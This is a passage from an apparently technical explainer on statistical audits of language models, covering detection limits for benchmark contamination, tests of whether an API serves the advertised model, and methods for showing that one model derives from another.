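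Other detectors can miss even deliberate contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined a Llama model that had been trained on benchmark questions and then given 156 steps of reinforcement learning. Three detectors had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Their averages before the reinforcement learning were little better, between 0.51 and 0.56.

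Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a limit on what any audit of this kind can achieve. They consider a benchmark with *m* questions, of which the model saw a fraction α in training. For each question, the auditor records some outcome *Y*, such as the model's loss. Unseen questions produce outcomes with distribution P₀ and seen questions produce outcomes with distribution P₁. The difference between the two is measured by ρ, where

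ρ² = E₀[(P₁(Y)/P₀(Y) − 1)²]

and E₀ is the average over unseen questions.

Suppose a model completes 10% of unseen questions word for word, and 25% of seen ones. A completion is then 2.5 times as probable for a seen question as for an unseen one, and a failure is 0.83 times as probable. This gives ρ² = 0.1 × 1.5² + 0.9 × 0.167² = 0.25, so ρ = 0.5.

Whether an audit can detect contamination depends on the product αρ√m. The seen questions shift the average outcome in proportion to α and ρ, while the random variation in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For a test with false-positive rate *a*,

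power ≤ a + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

If a model saw 10% of a 100-question benchmark and ρ is 0.5, no test of these outcomes with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than 32% power.

Canaries avoid this limit because their ρ is very large. If a model writes out a nine-digit canary half the time after training on it, and with probability one in a billion otherwise, ρ is about 16,000, so a single canary can be enough.

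A real detector usually reduces each outcome to a score, and its efficacy *e* is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. Efficacy can never exceed ρ. In the word-for-word example it is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.3 = 0.5, the maximum. For 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, the normal approximation gives

m ≈ (2.486/(αe))².

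The constant 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, from the false-positive rate, and 0.841, from the power. With α = 0.1 and e = 0.5, m is (2.486/0.05)², or about 2,470 questions. This assumes the auditor already knows the average score on unseen questions. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of clean questions, each group needs about 4,940.

Many benchmarks are smaller than this. The test set of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, has 1,319 questions. With the same efficacy and a known clean average, an audit of all of them would have 80% power only if the model had trained on at least 14% of them. Detecting a fraction half as large takes four times as many questions.

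The formula was unreliable for small audits. Shihab and colleagues trained small open models further on half of a text collection and used the other half as clean controls. For nine combinations of model and text source that passed their validity checks, they used the formula to choose the number of items that should give 80% power. The actual power was between 1% and 74%. The number of items from the formula was typically only about 59% of the number needed.

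The signals in these trials were strong, so the formula required very few items, between 8 and 42 in an earlier round. The researchers suspect that the normal approximation fails with so few items, though they did not isolate the cause. In three runs with weaker signals, where the formula required 208 to 371 items, it was accurate to within a factor of two. The 2,470 in the example is therefore a rough planning figure.

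Simulating the planned test on calibration data worked better. It never underestimated the number of items needed, and its estimates were at most twice that number. In one of the nine cases it gave no estimate.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on α that holds for any score distributions. But in six trials with 512 audited items, the bound never rose above zero, whatever the true fraction was.

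With 512 items per group, the margin of error is too large to certify that a model saw 10% of the items. For scores between 0 and 1, each group's average has a margin of 0.068. The auditor has to subtract both margins, 0.137 in total, from the difference between the audited and clean averages, and that difference would be at most about 0.1 if the model saw 10% of the items. In these trials, certifying that a model saw 10% or 20% of the items would have taken between about 3,500 and 79,000 items per group.

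All these calculations require questions known to be in the model's training data and matched questions known not to be. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither, for the same reasons that ordinary membership inference fails, and so cannot say how much contamination the test would have missed.

### How large an advantage could remain

Leaderboard readers may care more about the size of any unfair advantage than about whether the model ever saw the questions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tries to put an upper limit on that advantage. To certify that the advantage is below five points, an auditor has to reject the null hypothesis that it is five points or more.

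They drew 200 random questions from each of GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and prepared two private rewrites of each question with the same answer. They then compared the accuracy of five open models on the public wording and on the rewrites. OLMo-2-7B, for example, got 72.0% of the public GSM8K questions right and 70.5% of the rewrites. The difference was 1.5 points with a margin of 4.5, so the public wording could give an advantage of up to 6 points.

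The intervals for all ten combinations of model and benchmark included zero. The upper limit was about 5 points or less in four cases, between about 6 and 10 points in another four, and 19 and 21 points in the last two. In those two cases, fewer than 30 questions showed any difference between the wordings, so the ordinary approximate interval was unreliable and a distribution-free interval replaced it. Its margin was √(2 ln(40)/200), or 19.2 points.

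In the GSM8K audit, some models had also reached the length limit before finishing their answers. When Opoku and Banahene allowed longer answers, the upper limit for OLMo fell to about 4 points. For two other models it rose to 18 or 19 points, because they now answered so consistently that the wider interval applied.

These limits cover the difference in scores between two wordings, which may have causes other than contamination. If the rewrites are harder than the originals, a clean model can look contaminated. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original items of HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday scenes, than on paraphrases. Easier rewrites can hide a real advantage from contamination.

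Opoku and Banahene estimate the ordinary effect of rewriting by applying the same kind of rewriting to new questions that have never been public. They assume that this effect differs by at most two points between the new questions and the benchmark. They claim an advantage consistent with contamination only if it remains distinguishable from zero after accounting for the estimated effect and this possible difference.

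In simulations, this rule led to few false claims but had little power. With 200 audited questions and only 40 to 60 new ones, it detected a planted ten-point advantage in 5% of simulated GSM8K audits and 11% of simulated ARC audits. For a positive finding, Opoku and Banahene recommend Oren and colleagues' test instead.

A more serious limitation is that memorising the public wording can also improve a model's accuracy on the rewrites. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, repeating the experiment with four random seeds. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the public wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore show only a 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

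On ARC, the rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options. Training one model on the questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the public wording and 51 points on the rewrites, so the audit would have found no advantage for the public wording.

If 76% of the effect were also invisible in OLMo's GSM8K audit, a 6-point limit on the visible difference would allow a total advantage of 25 points. The true share could be quite different, since the 76% comes from small models and a deliberate, concentrated leak. If all of the effect carried over to the rewrites, which the interval does not exclude, the audit would put no limit on the total advantage.

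New problems of the same kind avoid this difficulty, because a model can't solve them by recalling a memorised answer. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, on which some model families had up to 8% lower accuracy. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult, since a model would also score lower if the new problems were harder.

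## Is an API serving the model it advertises?

Customers often reach a model through a company that did not develop it. Cloud providers host open models such as Meta's Llama, and resellers pass requests on to closed ones such as Claude. The customer pays for a named model but sees only the output text, so the provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

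Asking a model what it is doesn't settle which model an API is serving. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three non-Llama models a system prompt (a hidden instruction that precedes the user's message) saying they were Llama, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Without this instruction, models could name their family but rarely their size or precision. Text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing quantized models from the originals.

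A statistical test compares the API's replies with those of a reference model. The null hypothesis is that both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the sets:

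MMD = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the API's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

The test measures similarity with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. Suppose an auditor asks each source for a three-letter word four times. The reference model replies "cat", "cat", "cat" and "car", and the API replies "cot", "cot", "cot" and "cut". Two copies of "cat" match in three positions, while "cat" and "car" match in two, so the six pairs of reference replies have an average similarity of 2.5. The six pairs of API replies also average 2.5. The 16 pairs with one reply from each source average 1.75, so the MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.75 = 1.5.

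If both sources have the same distribution, the eight replies are exchangeable, and all 70 ways of assigning four to each source are equally likely. Only the actual assignment and the one that swaps the two sources give an MMD as high as 1.5, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A real audit has too many assignments to list, so the auditor shuffles the replies at random and applies the formula from the first section. Gao and colleagues' printed procedure omits the "1 +", which makes the p-values slightly too small. With several prompts, the test compares only replies to the same prompt.

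The Hamming kernel misses some differences. If a reference model replies "aa" or "bb" with equal probability, and an API replies "ab" or "ba" with equal probability, the two never give the same reply. But in both cases each letter is equally common in each position, so the true MMD is zero.

In simulations with five open models, Gao and colleagues collected ten replies to each of 25 prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It had little power against half precision, which uses 16 bits per weight instead of 32. Power also depended heavily on the model. The test detected 8-bit weights 79% of the time in Llama-3 8B but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B.

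In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* audited 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. A provider could reasonably use 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so the audit tested each endpoint against both versions and flagged it only if both tests rejected. This controls the false-positive rate. If an endpoint serves the 16-bit version, the 16-bit test rejects with a probability of at most the chosen level, so the probability that both tests reject is also at most that level.

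The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. It flagged an endpoint only if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected a match with the reference, so if all 31 had matched, the expected number of false flags would have been below one. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies were also less varied than the reference model's, so the difference could come from a different model or from a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens.

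### One reply per prompt

An auditor who sends the same prompt ten times is easy to notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one API reply per prompt:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the API once and runs the reference model on the same prompt 100 times.
2. At each position in a reply, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
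3. The auditor finds where the API's reply falls among the local ones, breaking ties at random. If 30 of the 100 local replies score lower, its position is 0.3.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the API serves the reference model.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the *n* positions sorted from smallest to largest,

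ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ (rᵢ − (2i − 1)/(2n))².

Positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost evenly spread and give ω² = 0.02. If the API often chooses tokens that the reference model ranks low, the positions cluster near 1. For example, positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61.

The positions are not exactly uniform under the null hypothesis. For example, with one local reply and no ties, they can only be 0 or 1. The error is small with 100 local replies, and changing the formula slightly to count the API's reply as one of the group removes it.

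The test requires much more access to the authentic model than to the API. The auditor must run that model with the API's sampling settings, see its token probabilities and generate 10,000 local replies for 100 API queries, so the test can't be used for closed models.

Zhu and colleagues measured power while varying the share of replies that came from a quantized model. Averaged over shares from 0 to 100%, the test's power against 4-bit versions of three models was 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. Against 8-bit versions it was 5% to 13%, little better than the 5% false-positive rate.

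### When honest providers fail the test

Both tests have a null hypothesis of exact equality, which an honest provider can easily violate by using different software, precision or sampling settings. Rejecting the null is then correct, but it doesn't show that the provider substituted another model. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a test with enough replies can detect differences too small to matter to customers.

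Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service every time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the MMD test to five models under various system prompts, temperatures and other deployment settings. The test flagged 29 of 30 set-ups that served the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared providers that served the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. An auditor therefore needs a null hypothesis that allows for differences between deployments of the same model before accusing a provider of substitution.

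### A list of legitimate configurations

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each audit setting, which differ in temperature, precision, system prompt, the cutoff for unlikely tokens and penalties for repeating words. The null hypothesis is that the API serves the advertised model in one of these configurations. This is called a composite null because it contains several possible distributions.

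The test assumes that an honest change of settings shifts all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution adds individual replies that are very improbable under the advertised model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each reply then gets the score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its expected value and variance under the advertised model. For example, if a reply has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and its total surprisal is 44, then z = 19/6, or about 3.2.

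To allow for an unknown temperature, the auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and uses the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits of each legitimate configuration, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and takes the highest. In one setting the threshold was 7 out of 200 replies, so an endpoint was flagged only if at least 8 replies scored above 3.

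Apart from simulation error, this keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for every configuration on the list, but not necessarily for others. Mei and colleagues therefore checked 26 real endpoints, which they classed as honest based on documentation and a short test. The highest false-positive rate was 6.9%, above 5% but within the 10% limit they had set. When they removed repetition and similar penalties from the list, in one setting the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

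What belongs on the list is partly a policy choice. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Customers would disagree about whether the added prompt makes it a different product.

With 200 queries, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution with at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD and rank-based tests had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same list. But API-TAIL's power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 queries, when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised Qwen model, served from the developer's platform with long replies.

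### A tolerance for small changes

An auditor can set a limit on how much behaviour may change instead of listing acceptable configurations. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who certified one version of a model and later wants to check the API. A scoring program rates every reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two versions' score distributions is at most ε.

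Each network in a class of small neural networks turns a behaviour score into a number φ between −q and q, where q is below 1/2. The distance is the largest difference in average φ between the two versions that any network in the class can produce.

The auditor sends the same prompt to both versions and bets on the result, as in the coin-flip example in the first section. If *b* is the old version's behaviour score and *b*′ the new one's, the auditor's money is multiplied by

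(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Under the null hypothesis, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε, so the expected factor is at most 1. Ville's inequality therefore limits the false-positive rate no matter when the audit stops. The auditor can keep training φ on earlier replies, as long as φ is fixed before the next ones arrive.

The tolerance reduces the test's power. With ε = 0.05, φ(b) = 0.3 and φ(b′) = 0.1, the money grows by a factor of 1.14, compared with 1.2 without a tolerance. If behaviour has not changed at all, the expected factor is 0.95.

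Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and tested for a change in toxicity with ε = 0. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. In comparisons of each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

A rejection certifies that the measured behaviour has shifted by more than ε. A regulator may care more about that shift than about whether the weights are the same. A cheaper model with the same distribution of toxicity scores would pass. The distance has no everyday unit, so the auditor may need to set ε by measuring how far acceptable changes to the model move the scores.

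### Substituting only some replies

A provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only a fraction *f* of requests. The API's replies then come from the mixture (1 − f)P + fR, where P is the advertised model's distribution and R is the substitute's.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, prompts the API for random numbers or strings, because different models' attempts at random output have different biases. A classifier trained on replies from known models scores how unusual each reply would be for the advertised model. A reply that scores above a chosen cutoff is called a "tell".

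Suppose the advertised model never produces a tell and the substitute produces one in half its replies. If the substitute answers 10% of queries, each reply has a 5% chance of containing a tell, so 32 queries give an 80% chance of seeing at least one. Halving the substitute's share to 5% doubles the number of queries needed for the same chance, to 64.

If the advertised model's replies also contain tells, the number of queries needed grows faster as the substituted share shrinks. Suppose 20% of the advertised model's replies contain a tell, compared with 40% of the substitute's. Substituting 10% of replies raises the overall rate to only 22%, and the auditor needs about 2,500 queries to detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. Detecting 5% substitution takes about 10,000 queries, so halving the share quadruples the number needed.

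Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that, among commercial models their classifier separated well, halving the substitution rate roughly doubled the number of queries needed to detect it. Substitution rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries. These counts are for reaching an AUC of 0.95, not for a test with a fixed false-positive rate. Their audit with a threshold fixed in advance used 80 queries and detected 30% substitution with an average power of 85%, at a measured false-positive rate of 1.7%. This result applies to 218 of the 272 pairs of models, because the other 54 were too hard to tell apart.

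The threshold depends on an estimate of how often the advertised model produces tells. In the example with 32 queries, an auditor who makes an accusation after one tell has a false-positive rate below 5% only if the advertised model produces tells in less than about 0.16% of its replies. To establish this with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 1,900 reference replies without a single tell.

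Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, avoid this estimate. For each possible share *f*, the auditor simulates, say, ten replies from the mixture, using samples from both models. A scoring function T, which must be positive and fixed beforehand, scores these and the API's actual reply Y. The evidence against that share is the e-value

e = 11 × T(Y) / (T(Y) + sum of the ten simulated scores).

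If the API's reply scores 3 and the scores of the ten simulated replies total 8, *e* is 3. If *f* is the true share, the eleven replies are exchangeable, so *e* averages 1 even if the scoring function is poor. For each candidate share, the auditor multiplies the values of *e* from successive replies and rules out the share once the product reaches 10. The probability that the audit ever rules out the true share is at most 10%.

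Cortinovis and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which a smaller Qwen model supplied 10% of the replies. Their method wrongly excluded the true share in fewer than 10% of audits. Their version of the IRIS interval, which is designed to be calculated only once, did so in more than 10% when they recalculated it after every reply.

To estimate the share of responses that come from a substitute model, the auditor needs to know which model it is and have samples from it. Showing that the share is above zero requires reference samples only from the advertised model, so that conclusion is valid whatever the substitute is. It still assumes that the outputs of an API serving the advertised model would match the reference distribution exactly.

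### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' KBF method can also audit closed models because it uses the developer's official API as the reference. It queries models for obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A model repeats the same answer to these questions, right or wrong, while other models often give different ones. Most models agree on more common facts, and a model's answers about extremely obscure ones vary from one query to the next.

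The auditor collects questions that the official model answers consistently, then asks it the same questions again to measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. The auditor calculates a 99% upper confidence bound on that disagreement rate, then uses a binomial test at the 5% level to check whether the suspect API disagrees with the official model's earlier answers more often than the bound.

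For GPT-5.4, the disagreement rate was 1.6% on 317 questions. The upper bound on that rate is about 4.1%, so an API fails if it disagrees on about 20 or more questions. If the answers are independent, the false-positive rate is at most 6%, which is 5% for the test plus 1% for the chance that the bound is too low. But the auditor sends up to ten questions in one request, so a single problem could affect several answers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an assumption.

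They tested 16 commercial endpoints against each other and detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier. All 16 controls, in which the API served the advertised model, passed. With only those 16 passes, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Another 28 controls passed in September 2026. KBF also raised no false alarms on the 30 set-ups without a substitution, where the MMD test had raised 29, and it detected all 60 substitutions in the same experiment.

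KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six resale platforms, and six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and a test at the 5% level would flag one or two of 28 endpoints by chance even if all of them served the advertised model. But chance cannot explain the results from one platform, where the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the official model. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as evidence of inconsistency with the official API and say independent evidence would be needed to establish the cause.

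For partial substitution, a permutation version of the test treats each request as a single unit, so answers within a request no longer have to be independent. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% power when the provider substituted between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the models.

The methods differ in what they require and in how well they control false positives:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Control of false positives |
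|---|---|---|
| MMD with permutation | Reference replies to the same prompts | Proved for exact equality |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights and sampling settings | Proved for exact equality, with the corrected formula |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and a list of configurations | Calibrated by simulation for the listed configurations |
| Behaviour-shift test | Replies from the earlier version and a scoring program | Proved for shifts up to ε |
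| IRIS | Samples from the reference and possible substitutes | Calibrated on sample replies |
| SLICE | Samples from the reference and the substitute | Proved for each possible share |
| KBF, main test | Access to the official API | Calibrated on repeated answers, assuming independence |

### Providers that recognise an audit

A provider that recognises audit queries can answer them with the advertised model and use a cheaper one for other queries. The auditor then sees only the advertised model's replies, so a valid test flags the provider no more often than its false-positive rate allows, however many queries the auditor sends. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise audit queries by matching prompts against known benchmarks or looking for repeated prompts.

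Requests for random digits are easy to recognise too. Zhu and colleagues make recognition harder by using prompts from real conversations, and Fang and colleagues do so by generating new questions and varying their wording. But Fang and colleagues don't claim that their method is secure against a provider that recognises their questions perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues have not tested theirs against a provider that knows how it works. Ruling out selective routing requires evidence about the computation itself, such as a cryptographic proof. A rejection remains valid even if the provider tries to evade the audit, because genuine replies can only make the API look more like the reference model.

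## Can one model be shown to derive from another?

A developer can download an open model, train it further and offer the result under a new name. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models by July. Licences often set conditions on this kind of reuse. Meta, for example, requires products that use Llama 3 to acknowledge it.

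*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two developers, Alice and Bob. Alice trained a model and suspects that Bob built his from it, but Bob offers his only through an API. Testing whether the two models are identical doesn't help her, because a fine-tuned copy would fail the test just as an independently trained model would.

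### Counting matching answers

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so a derivative should still answer many prompts as its parent does. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases a test on this. To check whether Bob's model derives from Alice's, the tester sends random unfinished sentences to both models and several control models. The controls are similar to Alice's model in purpose, but Bob can't have built his model from them. The tester then counts how often Bob's model picks the same next token as each of the others. If it matches Alice's model significantly more often than it matches every control, the tester concludes that it derives from Alice's.

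Suppose Bob's model matches Alice's on 62% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 58%. The test statistic is

z = 0.04 / √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 3000) = 3.2,

which gives a p-value of about 0.0008. With 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of 0.16.

The null hypothesis is that Bob's model is at least as similar to some control as it is to Alice's. A small p-value therefore certifies that Bob's model is more similar to Alice's than to any control, and it accounts only for the random choice of prompts. To conclude that Bob used Alice's model, the tester must also assume that independent models would not be this similar. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that independent models trained on similar data may violate this assumption, and that they can measure the resulting errors but cannot derive a bound on them.

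### Similar models with no common ancestor

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two separately trained models can agree more often than a model and its fine-tune. Both models have 1.4 billion parameters and belong to Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and training order are public. One was trained on a large text collection called the Pile, and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The two models chose the same next token on 79.8% of prompts. A fine-tune of the first model matched it on 77.1%, and ten unrelated control models matched it on 49% to 65%. The similarity test gave the two separately trained models a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

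More prompts would only make this p-value smaller, because the similarity is real. Nikolić and colleagues saw the same effect in a collection of 531 small models. Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives they detected from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of positive verdicts that were correct from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls mattered far more, and with only four picked at random, fewer than 10% of positive verdicts were correct.

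Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence of derivation than shared answers in general. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. Across 770 pairs of models, this method detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a measured false-positive rate of 1%. That rate applies to the unrelated pairs in the collection and could be different for unrelated models trained on nearly the same data.

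Models from different companies can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One may derive from the other, or they may have learned from the same data, and the agreement alone can't show which.

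### What a provenance set guarantees

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of candidate ancestors and return a smaller set that should contain all the true ones. Their null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally distant from Bob's model, where distance might be the share of prompts on which the two models' next tokens differ. To test it, they shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than the shuffles would produce, they move it into the set and repeat the test on the remaining candidates, until the closest one left is not significantly closer.

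The procedure guarantees that, in the limit of many prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − *a*. This limits the probability of missing a true ancestor but not of wrongly including other models, so a procedure that always returned the whole list would also satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the proof's definition of true ancestors, which are the candidates with the smallest expected distance from Bob's model. By this definition, even a list of unrelated models contains an ancestor. A grandparent doesn't count if the parent is also on the list, because similarity fades with each generation in Qiu and colleagues' own measurements.

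By a second theorem, the procedure finds exactly the right set, with a probability that approaches 1, if every ancestor is closer to Bob's model than every unrelated candidate by some fixed margin. The procedure also relies on the unrelated candidates being about equally distant from Bob's model. The Pythia pair breaks that condition, because if Bob's model were the first Pythia model and the list contained the second one and the ten controls, the second would be noticeably closer than the controls and would enter the set.

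In experiments on 455 models, the method worked well for narrowing down a list of possible ancestors, which is how Qiu and colleagues expect auditors to use it. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set it returned contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. They also propose treating a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a derivative. But a high p-value may only mean that the test had too little power, for example because Bob fine-tuned the model heavily.

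### The order of the training data

Alice can avoid the assumption about similarity by using randomness from her own training run. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model retains passages from late in training slightly better than those from early in training.

Potts, a co-author of the test, explains why in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026). The paper describes an experiment that inserted a passage into the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then slowly rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. The model's memory of each passage fades in this way as training continues, so by the end it has faded most for the earliest passages. In another model, the test's lead authors compared groups of passages from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. At step 80,000, the later a group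 had appeared in training, the lower its average loss. A model trained on the same passages in a different order showed no such pattern.

Kuditipudi and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Alice draws a random sample of *n* passages from her training data and looks up when her model trained on each one.
2. She obtains the log-probability that Bob's model gives to each passage. To allow for some passages being easier than others, she subtracts the log-probability from a reference model, which here means a model known to be independent of her training run.
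3. She ranks the passages by training time and by this difference, then calculates Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between a passage's two ranks.
4. She compares ρ with the values she gets after randomly shuffling the training times.

Suppose Alice tests five passages, and Bob's model ranks them in the order of training except that the second and third are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only the original and the four that swap two adjacent passages give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.042.

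Alice's random order works like a canary, although she did not plan it as one. The null hypothesis is that Bob's model is independent of her shuffle. If so, all 120 orders are equally likely, whatever scores his model gives. Bob may have trained on the same passages in his own order, and his model may predict some of them much better than others. Neither affects the false-positive rate, because Alice's shuffle did not depend on his model.

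For large samples, Alice can replace the shuffles with the statistic t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), which approximately follows a t-distribution. The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of 0.26 with 1,000 passages and about 10⁻¹⁰ with 100,000. For ranks, these p-values are approximate, although the paper calls them exact, and the approximation is good at this sample size. The paper's formula for the shuffling version can give a p-value of zero, so Alice should use (1 + b)/(1 + M) from the first section.

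### Results on real derivatives

The researchers tested 41 models that various developers built from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia and 1 to 5 million passages for OLMo. The abstract reports p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions.

The test also separated the models that the similarity test had failed to separate. The p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the genuine Pythia fine-tune and 0.96 for the independent model trained on the Pile without duplicates. Six other models trained on neither of the Pythia orders, including Llama 3, all had p-values above 0.1.

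The model pythia-2.8b-deduped appears to be mislabelled. According to its documentation, it was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its p-value was 0.91 for that version's training order and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the full Pile's.

The test found no convincing evidence for three of the derivatives, all with 1.4 billion parameters. Their loss on the original training text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. As Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, Bob evades the test here but makes his model much worse. A developer who needs a model for one narrow task might accept that, and Potts mentions editing the weights as a possible way to evade the test with less damage to the model.

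### What access Alice needs

The basic test requires log-probabilities for passages that Alice supplies, which many commercial APIs don't provide. If Bob's API returns only text, Alice can send the first 16 tokens of each passage and check how often the model produces the correct next token. In a trial on OLMo-7B itself, with 3 million passages, one reply per passage gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and four replies gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

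Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with 64 million tokens would have cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. But their plan involves 56 million requests, so a query limit could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

Power also depends on the reference model. In one test on a Pythia model with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was an independent Pythia model of the same size, 0.008 when it was Llama 3, and 0.21 when there was no reference. A company that has trained only one very large model will not have a reference that matches it so closely.

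### When Alice has only Bob's text

Alice may suspect that Bob uses her model to write social media posts, but be unable to query the model he uses. She can then count how often sequences of up to eight tokens in his posts also occur in the data from each training step, and test whether matches are more frequent for later steps. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million. After another 43,000 steps of training, the median with 19 million tokens rose to 0.29.

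A second method needs much less text but more computation. Alice repeats the last part of her training run several times, reshuffling the data each time. She then checks whether her original model gives Bob's text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With models of 3 million parameters trained on short stories, 320 tokens of text were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. Checks on text from independently trained models suggested that these approximate p-values were, if anything, too high.

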